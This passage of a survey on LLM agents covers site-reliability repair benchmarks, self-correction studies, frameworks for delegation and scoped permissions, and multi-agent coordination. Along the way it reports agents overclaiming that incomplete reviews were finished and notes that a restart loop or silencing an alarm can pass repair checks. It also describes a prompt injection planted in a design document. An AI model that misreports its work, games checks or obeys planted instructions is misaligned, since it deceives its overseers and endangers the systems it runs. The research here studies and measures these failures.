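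Repeating a failed action can also do damage. When a payment times out, the charge may have gone through without a confirmation, so a retry could charge the customer twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action changes nothing (as when setting a cap to 50), or if the receiving system discards duplicates. Returning an agent to an earlier saved state creates the same danger, because the agent may have no record of what it did after that state was saved. The paper cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment in this way.

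### SREGym

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents repair 90 faults in live systems. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) The systems are demonstration applications, including a shop and a hotel booking service, with simulated customers. The faults range from a wrong port number to a failing disk. Unlike the recorded incidents in Cloud-OpsBench, a live system responds to the agent's actions, so a bad repair can make things worse.

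The agent first submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and reports when it has finished. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. The diagnosis needs seven points to pass. These verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

A program tests the repair by checking the system's state and whether users' requests succeed, because an agent could otherwise pass by silencing the alarm. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

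Each agent tried each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with background noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, while Stratus was built for this kind of work. The table gives the share of successful runs, first without noise and then with it.

| Agent and language model | Diagnosed | Repaired | Both |
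|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Without noise, Claude Code repaired more faults than it diagnosed. Its repair succeeded in 83.6 per cent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 54.1 per cent after a wrong one. Together these account for its repair rate:

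0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541 ≈ 0.607 + 0.148 = 0.755.

Runs with a wrong diagnosis accounted for about a fifth of all successful repairs (roughly 40 of 204), contributing 0.148 of the overall success rate of 0.755. With noise, their share rose to about 30 per cent.

Some of these repairs were lucky, with the agent matching a symptom to a familiar remedy without knowing the cause. Others succeeded because the agent kept trying. It submits its diagnosis before it starts the repair, so it may find the real cause later, after a first attempt fails. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. A fifth is therefore an upper estimate of how often Claude Code fixed something it never understood.

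A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a repair. Claude Code failed to repair the fault in about one in six of the runs where it had diagnosed it correctly. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed fewer faults than Claude Code but repaired slightly more, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. The two harnesses differ in many other ways, so comparing Stratus with and without this ability would give stronger evidence. The choice of language model mattered even more. In the same harness, Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired the fault twice as often as Kimi K2.5.

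### Stopping at the first anomaly

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. It had little effect on repair, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time. Clark and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for.

In one problem, the program that serves a shop's web pages lacked a setting it needed. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that program in any run. Stratus identified another program's low memory limit as the cause, but raising that limit did not help the shop's customers. Claude Code identified the software that records the path of each request as the cause.

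Agents sometimes saw the right evidence and still kept their first explanation. In another problem, a program crashed because somebody had changed the password of the database it depended on. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen that the program could reach the database over the network and that only the database connection failed, which suggests a rejected password. In one run, the agent several times mentioned the command that sets the password, then returned to the memory explanation.

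The agents did especially badly on a failing disk that occasionally returned read errors. None of the nine runs without noise scored above 0.22 out of 1 for diagnosis. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's handling of errors. A human engineer who saw "input/output error" would normally examine the disk, but no agent did.

Self-sustaining overloads, which engineers call metastable failures, were also difficult. In one problem, a hotel booking service times out connections after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. It receives 3,000 requests a second, which it can barely handle. When something briefly slows the processors, requests time out and retry together, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the processors have recovered.

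Each such problem combines a visible misconfiguration with a limit on computing resources that produces no error message. Agents usually found the misconfiguration, but none worked out how the two interacted. Some repaired the service anyway by correcting the misconfiguration and then restarting the affected programs, which cleared the backlog of retries. In a related problem, an agent inferred from a delay of about 300 milliseconds that a network rule was slowing traffic. No such rule existed, and the agent never restarted the programs.

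These harder kinds of failure make up 13 of the 90 problems. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired them in 28.2 per cent of runs, compared with 60.8 per cent for problems from older benchmarks. With noise, it repaired the same 13 in 48.7 per cent of runs. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so this difference of 8 runs out of 39 gives an idea of how much chance affects results on so few problems.

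### SRE-Marathon

An engineer on call may face several incidents at once without being told when each one begins. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) tests agents under these conditions. Each run introduces about sixty faults into a live application at an increasing rate over an hour, then continues for half an hour without new ones. An average of about six faults are active at a time, rising to as many as eleven at the peak. Some come from plausible code changes that have passed the usual tests.

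Every two minutes, the harness starts the agent, gives it the history of alerts and whatever notes it saved earlier, and stops it after 110 seconds. The agent has to do three things about each fault:

- group the alerts that belong to it into an incident
- locate the faulty service and the exact piece of code, setting or other item responsible
- repair it while it is still active

For each fault *f*, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the agent succeeds at grouping, location and repair respectively, and 0 if it does not. With *N* faults, the score is

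100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3,

where *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected password, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent faces four faults. It handles the first completely and earns 1. It groups the alerts for the second but names the wrong setting, so it earns ⅓. It earns nothing for the third, which it locates without grouping the alerts, or for the fourth, which it misses. The score is 100 × (1 + ⅓)/4 = 33.3, or 16.7 if the agent also tried to read the password. Because of the products in the formula, a repair earns credit only if the agent has also located the fault. Under this rule, many of Claude Code's repairs on SREGym would not have counted.

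Tian and colleagues compared ten methods and ran nine of them with each of two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows a selection.

| Method and language model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.6 |
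| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

The best score was 41.3 out of 100. Despite its name, Keep-agent is close to a workflow. Fixed rules group the alerts, then a language model makes one plan per invocation, which other software carries out. Keep-agent was the only method to handle any faults from start to finish, and it handled only three, one with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna. ORBIT earned 25.6 points purely by grouping alerts, so a method can get a respectable score without repairing anything.

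The Runbook is a table of rules like those an engineer might write for the night shift. If a service returns errors, the Runbook rolls it back to its previous version. If a service is unavailable, the Runbook runs more copies of it, and for most other alerts it restarts something. The Runbook came second, and its repair rate of 2.4 per cent was the highest of any method.

Users received 11 per cent more failed or slow responses under the Runbook than in a run where nothing intervened. This is only weak evidence that its repairs did harm, because differences of this size can evidently arise with few or no interventions. OpsMem, another method, made just five changes in three runs with Kimi K2.5, and its figure was 24 per cent worse than doing nothing. ORBIT made no changes, and its figure was 7 per cent better.

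### Why the repairs failed

Most methods tried to repair faults, and more than half of their actions reached a service with an active fault, but the remedy usually did not fix it. For example, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions with Kimi K2.5 went to services whose faults it never repaired. Some methods also acted too late or on healthy services. Nearly half of Keep-agent's actions affected no service with an active fault.

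As faults accumulated, the agents wrote more reports without doing much more about the faults. ReAct went from 4 reports per invocation to 36, while its information lookups rose only from 9 to 14.

Two runs with the same type of fault show how much the order of actions matters. In both, a service had received a faulty reference to the program it should run, and the agent needed to roll the service back. Keep-agent did this three minutes after the fault appeared. The service was healthy within another five minutes, two minutes before the benchmark would have removed the fault. Claude Code also found the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the harness rejected. It rolled the service back with only two minutes left, and the repair did not take effect in time.

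The short life of each fault probably explains a good deal of the low repair rate. A fault lasts between four and twelve minutes, which gives the agent between two and six invocations. Keep-agent's successful repair needed up to eight minutes, so the same repair could have failed on a fault that lasted only six. On SREGym, where agents could work without interruption, Claude Code took 702 seconds on average to complete a repair, or nearly twelve minutes. (This average includes runs that reached the time limit.)

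Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules, in which faults stayed until the end of the run. It repaired 50 per cent of faults when there were five and 18 per cent when there were ten, compared with 0.6 per cent in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways, including the interval between invocations, so extra time and a lighter workload may not fully explain the improvement. Even with five faults, ReAct completed all three steps of grouping, locating and repairing for only 17 per cent of them. With ten, the most common outcome was an action that failed to repair the fault.

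Stronger language models might also do better. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna partly for their low cost, and Kimi K2.5 was the weakest language model on SREGym. The two models had similar repair rates, neither above 2.4 per cent in any harness. Nobody has yet shown how much a stronger model would help with sixty faults.

The ranking of methods is uncertain too, because each method ran only once per application with each language model. ReAct's score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three different schedules for the same application. Scoring for location also requires an exact match, so an agent that names the right cause in other words gets no credit. SREGym is the better guide for the shop, which has one fault that lasts all evening. SRE-Marathon is closer to a bad night at a large company, though its faults disappear unusually fast.

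### An agent's own mistakes

The shop's agent may also make a mistake of its own. For example, it may correctly decide to restore the cap but edit the configuration of the test shop instead of the live one. To recover, it needs to detect the problem, locate the mistake in its earlier steps, and correct it. If it detects the problem but wrongly concludes that its diagnosis was the mistake, it may abandon a correct explanation and start investigating the payment company again.

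In 2023, Jie Huang and co-authors reported that language models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. To find out which ability was missing, Li (*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, 2026) gave three older language models 500 school mathematics problems each and collected their wrong answers. Li then asked each model whether its solution was correct, and separately asked it to check the solution and fix any errors.

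| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Detected as wrong | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Corrected in one review | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Corrected with a hint about the location | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of its wrong answers than it detected. This is possible because a language model asked to check a solution may solve the problem again and reach a different answer, even if it never identifies the error. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but usually failed to correct them in one review.

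The detection rates are hard to interpret, though, because Li tested only wrong answers. A language model that called every solution wrong would detect 100 per cent of its errors. For the same reason, the study does not show how many correct answers a review would have turned into wrong ones.

Li argues that stronger language models correct a smaller share of their errors because their errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem rather than miscalculating. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five. Its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

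Li also concludes that hints about an error's location hurt every language model, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The hints were the model's own guesses about where it had gone wrong, and Li does not report how often they were right, so the experiment barely measures how well the models locate errors.

Ideally, an agent notices a mistake before acting on it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this with four small open language models, which stated their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. Their stated confidence was almost useless for telling wrong steps from right ones, scoring between 0.500 and 0.561 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average confidence stayed above 95 per cent even at the first mistake.

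When Theron inserted doubt into the language models' reasoning, the models could often recover from their mistakes, which suggests that the main obstacle was noticing them. But doubt about correct steps made the models discard good reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. Telling the shop's agent to distrust everything it has done could therefore do more harm than good.

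### When the mistake seems to be someone else's

Language models are often better at pointing out an error that appears to come from someone else. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label showing a claim's source could explain this. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which it carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the same claim as a user message, a tool result, or an entry in the system's memory.

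The tests covered nine language models in twelve combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model named the claim and rejected it. The largest increase in each of these ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4 on mathematics, the rate rose from 53 to 93 per cent when the claim came from the user.

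The extra copy of the claim explains part of the effect, since it draws attention to the right place. To separate the copy's effect from the label's, Chen and colleagues presented the claim to Qwen2.5-72B in several ways. The model rejected the claim in 16.7 per cent of cases with no extra copy, 40 per cent when the copy stood apart but had no outside label, and 70 per cent when the label presented it as a memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped.

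These gains were in reporting errors and hardly changed the final answers. Language models had often reached the right answer without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. Stating the correction could still be useful in the shop, where an engineer or another program may act on the earlier statement.

The method also requires somebody to know which claim is wrong, because the researchers chose which claim to repeat. A harness could present the agent's entire diagnosis as a colleague's report and ask for objections, but the study did not test this. An outside label can also increase errors. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3 per cent of cases, but it did so in 70 per cent when the researchers told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

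### Recovering during a task

Each action gives an agent new evidence, which is an advantage over a language model that rereads its own arithmetic. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. They counted an error as recovered if the agent later removed it or found a way around it without outside help.

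In one record, an agent looking for flights from Seattle typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later, then reopened the airline's website and continued the search.

Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52 per cent. On the desktop tasks, the rate was 45.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 recovered from 32.8 per cent of its errors on websites, but its harness and tasks were different, so the lower rate does not show that it was worse at recovering.

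Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, though one took 78. Agents that visibly recognized an error typically did so about one step after making it, but how long they took to correct it varied more. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without any sign that it had recognized the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually choose the right product and move on.

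Agents completed 60 per cent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 per cent when they recovered from some, and 21 per cent when they recovered from none. We would expect this pattern if a single remaining error often spoils a task, but it does not prove that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks may allow both. For example, if the agent restores the cap on the live shop but never notices that it has also disabled the order confirmation emails, checkout is still partly broken.

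After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to recover from.

Duan and colleagues then tried to predict whether the agent would recover by itself when it made an error. Their system identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors that would persist, depending on the language model. They did not test whether stepping in at those moments would have helped.

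Whether to wait also depends on how much harm the error could cause in the meantime. If the shop's agent has typed a search into the wrong box, the engineer can let it continue for a few steps. If it has started refunding the wrong customers, each step may send out more money, so the engineer should stop it even if it would probably notice the mistake soon.

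## Delegating tasks to other agents

Once checkout works again, the shop has to find customers who paid during the failure but have no order. Its agent could call a function that compares the payment company's records with the order database. The function applies the same rule every time, such as matching order numbers, and its programmer could foresee most of the ways it might fail.

The agent could also give the job to a second agent, which would have some discretion. When a charge has no order number, the second agent might match it by name and amount, ask for help or leave it out. Discretion helps with cases that no rule covers, but it also allows unexpected failures, such as mistaking two customers called Anna Smith for one. The second agent needs access to the payment records too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning authority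 and responsibility as well as splitting up a task.

### The delegation cycle

In the shop, the whole process might go like this.

1. Split the task. The first agent keeps watching the failure rate and separates out a job that doesn't depend on it: listing every charge without an order.
2. Choose a delegate. It picks an agent that has matched payments with orders before, not the one that answers customers' emails.
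3. Specify the result and the limits. It asks for a table of names, charge numbers and amounts for all payments since six o'clock. The second agent has twenty minutes and must not contact anyone.
4. Grant permissions. The second agent may read payments and orders for the next hour. It may not issue refunds.
5. Monitor. Every five minutes, the second agent reports how many charges it has checked.
6. Verify. The payment company confirmed 640 charges and the database has 430 orders, so the table should have 210 rows. The first agent compares the totals, then looks up ten rows itself, because a table of the right length could still contain the wrong customers.
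7. Take the work back if necessary. If the second agent stops responding or the table fails the check, the first agent withdraws the permissions, then finishes the job or assigns it to someone else.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The first agent knows from reading the logs that many customers pressed "pay" several times. If it doesn't mention this, the second agent may delete two of a customer's three charges as duplicates, although the shop owes the customer money for all three.

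### Contracts and trust

Computer scientists worked out parts of this cycle long before language models. In 1980, Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, which lets programs on different computers share work by bidding for tasks, as firms bid for contracts. A program with a task announces it, along with who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Other programs send bids based on their abilities, and the first program awards the task to the most suitable bidder. The winner can divide the task and announce the parts in the same way.

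Smith designed the protocol for programs that cooperate. In an open market, a bid is an unverified claim, so a program that overestimates its ability may win the task. Tomašev and colleagues note that research on multi-agent systems has produced many ways to divide work but has lacked mechanisms for enforcing accountability.

In 1998, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone described delegation as one agent making another agent's action part of its own plan. The other agent need not know about this. For example, the shop's agent might count on the payment company to publish its nightly report. In stronger forms, the two agents have an agreement.

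Castelfranchi and Falcone analysed trust as a set of beliefs, including that the other agent is able to do the task and that it will do it. The first belief can be true when the second is false, as when an agent is able to match payments with orders but stops halfway through the records.

### When delegation pays

Delegation pays only if the work it saves is worth more than the work it creates:

*C*_self − *C*_delegate > *C*_specify + *C*_check + *pL*,

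where *p* is the probability that the delegate fails and *L* is the resulting loss. Suppose the shop's engineer can delegate either of two jobs, listing the missing orders or deciding which customers deserve compensation. All the numbers below are invented, and they convert computing costs into minutes of the engineer's time.

| | List the missing orders | Decide on compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer does the job | 60 | 60 |
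| Delegate does the job | 10 | 10 |
| Saving | 50 | 50 |
| Specifying the job | 8 | 8 |
| Checking the result | 5 | 45 |
| Expected failure (0.1 × 60) | 6 | 6 |
| Net gain | 31 | −9 |

The two jobs differ only in how long they take to check. The engineer can check the list by comparing totals and looking up a few rows, but to check the compensation decisions she has to read most of the cases herself. With these numbers, delegation saves time only if checking takes less than 36 minutes.

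She could skip the check, but then she would find out about mistakes from angry customers. If a failure then costs her 600 minutes instead of 60, the expected loss is 60 minutes, and delegating the compensation decisions leaves her 18 minutes worse off. (She might still delegate at a loss if she had something more urgent to do.)

### The Google DeepMind framework

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for making such decisions. They list eleven relevant properties of a task: its complexity, importance, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource needs and constraints, and four others that especially affect how far to trust a delegate.

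| Property | Easier to delegate | Harder to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Listing charges without orders | Explaining why sales fell last month |
| Reversibility | Drafting an email to customers | Sending it |
| Context needed | Converting a table to another format | Choosing which customers to ring first |
| Subjectivity | Adding up refunds | Designing a logo |

Short, predictable and unimportant tasks fall below what they call a "complexity floor", where arranging the delegation would take more effort than the task is worth. If a result is too hard to check, they recommend splitting the task until somebody can check each part. This has limits, since the shop could check the name, amount and spelling in a letter of apology without learning whether the whole letter would offend its reader.

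Reversibility also determines what to do when a delegate fails. The delegator can automatically reassign a task whose effects it can undo. If an important task is irreversible, the delegator should stop the work or call a person.

Suppose the shop's agent (A) passes the missing orders to an accounting firm's agent (B), which asks a third agent (C) to read scanned receipts. In the proposed framework, authority shrinks along the chain, so C can access only the receipts. Each agent is responsible for the work it accepts, even if it delegates that work, so if C misreads a receipt, A holds B accountable and B holds C accountable. A checks B's work and B's signed statement that it has checked C's. This leaves A dependent on B's ability to check, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a third party could certify B's methods.

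Agents in a long chain may pass on any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, even if it no longer fits what the original person wanted. One proposed safeguard is for agents to recognize when a request is ambiguous in its context, and then question it or ask a person to verify it. But if agents ask too often, people begin to approve the requests without reading them.

A long chain also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, since the person who made the original request can't be expected to audit every agent further down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get renewed authority from a person.

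However, an agent cannot pay damages. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that AI agents have no natural legal personality, and propose tying each agent's actions to a responsible human through authorization that expires. In the shop's case, "B is liable" would have to mean that the accounting firm is liable.

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as how strongly the delegator believes that the delegate can carry out a task within its stated limits and as the delegator intended. They distinguish it from reputation, a public record of past work. A shop's agent that has correctly issued 500 refunds of under £20 has a good reputation, but the shop may still not trust it with a £5,000 refund. An agent could also improve its record by accepting only easy tasks, so the researchers suggest credentials for particular skills. New agents would start with low spending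 caps and close supervision, and gain authority as they proved reliable.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but report no experiments with it. *AESP* (2026), which describes an economic protocol for AI agents, matches nine of the framework's requirements with specific mechanisms. Engineers can therefore build something that corresponds to the framework, but this doesn't show whether agents would then delegate better. The available experiments test individual steps, such as choosing a delegate.

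### What agent protocols standardize

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to call tools and read outside data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, standardizes how agents find each other and exchange tasks. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its abilities. After accepting a task, it sends status updates while it works. The shop's agent might use MCP to read the payment records and A2A to pass the missing orders to the accounting firm's agent.

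Neither protocol guarantees that the delegate does good work. An agent's card lists its abilities without proving them. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A accepts a task as complete when the delegate marks it complete, and MCP has no built-in way to record reputation or assign liability. AP2, a related protocol for payments, can cap how much a delegate spends but can't verify what the money bought. Zhu and Cai note more generally that a specification shows which messages systems can exchange, not whether the agents are competent.

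Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a field to A2A tasks for the evidence a delegate must supply. The shop could require a table whose total matches the number of missing orders, and an agent that couldn't produce one would have to decline the task at the start.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that MCP requires OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. An OAuth token can permit an agent to read orders but not change them, so it seems too strong to describe MCP's access as all or nothing. The larger problem is that the token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, even if circumstances change. OAuth also works poorly when a task passes through a chain of agents, because each agent that passes it on may need another token nested inside the last.

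### Limited authority

In their paper of June 2026, Ibrahim and Li distinguish six forms of delegation, which can be combined.

| Form | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Full | The second agent may do anything the engineer may do |
| Scoped | It may read payments and orders but not change them |
| Conditional | It may read them only from the shop's own network |
| Time-limited | Its permission ends at nine o'clock |
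| Depth-limited | It may not pass its permission on, or may do so only once |
| Group | It may issue a large refund only if two managers agree |

Their system stores people, agents, permissions and delegations as a graph, and consults the graph whenever an agent tries to do something. They prove that if the system allows agent *a* to perform action *r* on object *o*, there must be a person *u* for whom three things hold:

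- *u* may perform *r* on *o*.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

If the engineer's delegation expires at nine, the second agent's next request fails without anyone having to find and cancel a token, even if the agent is halfway through the payment records.

Limiting an agent's authority can also contain an attack. In one example, a planning agent lets one agent read a design document and another write to a code repository. The document includes a malicious instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may be fooled, but it doesn't have permission to carry out the instruction.

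The reading agent could still repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planning agent might then ask the writing agent to carry it out with valid permissions. Limits on authority also don't prevent mistakes within those limits. The shop's second agent can't issue refunds, but it can return a list of the wrong customers to someone who can.

Ibrahim and Li tested how much their checks slow a system down, using synthetic data modelled on document storage and workplace chat. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds with up to about 786,000 relationships in the graph, though the added rules made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long. They did not measure how many real attacks the system would stop. The proof assumes that every attempted action goes through the check.

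### How well agents choose when to delegate

Agents differ greatly in how readily they delegate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files, with prompts that neither required nor prohibited delegation. GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the Codex agents never delegated.

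*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents delegate at the right times, using 89 office tasks labelled as needing delegation and 77 labelled as not needing it. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 that an agent does not delegate, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 that it does. An agent that delegates 60 of the 89 and 20 of the 77 would have an under-delegation rate of 33 per cent and an over-delegation rate of 26 per cent.

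Agents delegated too little when their helpers had general roles such as "explorer" and "coder", and too much when the harness made them consult a planner first. They did best with specialized helpers, such as a financial analyst or a report writer.

The highest overall score without hints about the correct delegation was 24.6 per cent, for GLM-5.3. This is better than it sounds, because the score is the match between the agent's delegations and the recommended ones, multiplied by the average benefit in success, speed and cost. A benefit of 50 per cent means no change from working alone, so an agent that followed every recommendation and gained nothing would score 50 per cent.

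The recommendations are also open to question. Ding and colleagues based them on two principles, doing work in parallel and keeping bulky search results out of the main agent's context, rather than on trials showing that each delegation helped. When agents did delegate, costs usually rose. Most of the open-source language models became faster and more successful, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 became slower and less successful.

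### Choosing a delegate

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eleven language models pass parts of their tasks to one another. It varied what the delegating model knew about the others, and defined the best delegate as the model with the highest success rate at the relevant skill in a separate set of tasks.

| Information about the other models | Chose the best delegate |
|---|---|
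| Names only | 14.2% |
| Descriptions from public sources, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Summaries by other language models, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Past success rates, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Past success rates, available on request | 29.5% |

Picking at random from ten other agents would find the best one about 10 per cent of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance when they were given just the names. Reliable records of past work helped, as assumed in the DeepMind framework, but vendors' claims and public rankings did not. The highest figure comes from only 122 delegations, compared with 339 when the models were given only the names, so the models may also have become more selective about when to delegate.

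Better choices did not noticeably improve the final results, probably because the models rarely delegated. Even on the tasks that encouraged delegation most, they did it less than once per two tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation could raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points. This is an optimistic upper limit because it assumes the best model for one skill could do the entire task at its usual success rate for that skill.

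Some models also favoured others from the same company. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it delegated only 52 times. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other model less often than expected by chance.

### Writing instructions and checking results

A delegate in *DecisionBench* receives only the text that the delegating model writes for it, not the earlier conversation. It won't have any fact that the text leaves out, such as the repeated payments in the shop. There is less evidence about how often agents leave out something important. The scoring guide for *SwarmBench* (2026) penalizes agents for making vague requests such as "check this", giving several helpers overlapping jobs, never giving a helper a clear task, or waiting for a helper's answer and then ignoring it.

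Accepting a delegate's wrong answer may be a greater danger. The experiments by Zhu, Ma and colleagues on faulty tool calls showed that an agent may not check plausible but wrong data unless its prompt includes a warning. A delegate's report could mislead an agent in the same way, and it may come with a confident explanation.

Such reports often exaggerate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that when Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left a review incomplete, they explicitly overclaimed in 74.1 per cent of runs without delegation and 55.8 per cent of runs with it. Delegation may not explain the difference, because the agents chose when to delegate and did so more in some scenarios than in others. But even at the lower rate, the shop's agent can't rely on a report that the work is complete. If the second agent returns 150 rows and reports that it has checked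 every charge, the shop's agent can tell that 60 are missing by comparing the number of rows with the expected 210.

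## Coordination among several agents

An agent that hands over one job, such as listing the missing orders, stays in charge of everything else. In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate contexts work on the same task. To find out why the checkout is broken, the shop could have one agent examine the payment company, another the database and a third the day's configuration changes. They might find the fault sooner than a single agent, but only if somebody combines their findings. The second agent would find that all five database connections are busy, and the third that a configuration change had reduced the number from fifty.

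### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by which agents can send messages to which. A fifth replaces messages with a common store.

| Arrangement | In the shop | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent investigates alone, and a final step joins the reports together | Contradictions and connections between reports, since nobody compares them |
| Central coordinator | One agent assigns the jobs and combines the reports | Any detail that a report leaves out |
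| Peer to peer | The agents read and criticize each other's findings over several rounds | A correct view that only one agent holds |
| Hybrid | A coordinator assigns the jobs, and the agents also message each other | Messages that agents misread or that conflict with the coordinator's |
| Shared workspace | The agents post findings in a common store and search it | Findings that nobody searches for |

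*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case study of the peer-to-peer problem, in which agents that criticized each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. The chain produced a confident forecast based on very little evidence.

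Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain the loss with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent would have in its context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the database agent reads "5 of 5 connections in use" and reports "all connections in use", a coordinator can no longer tell whether the limit is 5 or 50. A single agent with all of *C* could always write the same messages to itself and answer from those, so at its best it does at least as well as the team.

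The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but real language models overlook things in long or confusing texts. It also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent. Three agents that make tool calls in parallel may collect evidence that one agent would not have had time to find, and the inequality does not cover that case.

### When a team helps

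The 2026 revision of Kim and colleagues' study measures the net result of these effects. It combines nine language models, six benchmarks and five arrangements (a single agent and the first four in the table above). This gives 260 configurations rather than 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. All configurations used the same prompts and tool calls and had equal computing budgets. The table shows the relative change in average success rate for two of the arrangements, compared with a single agent.

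| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
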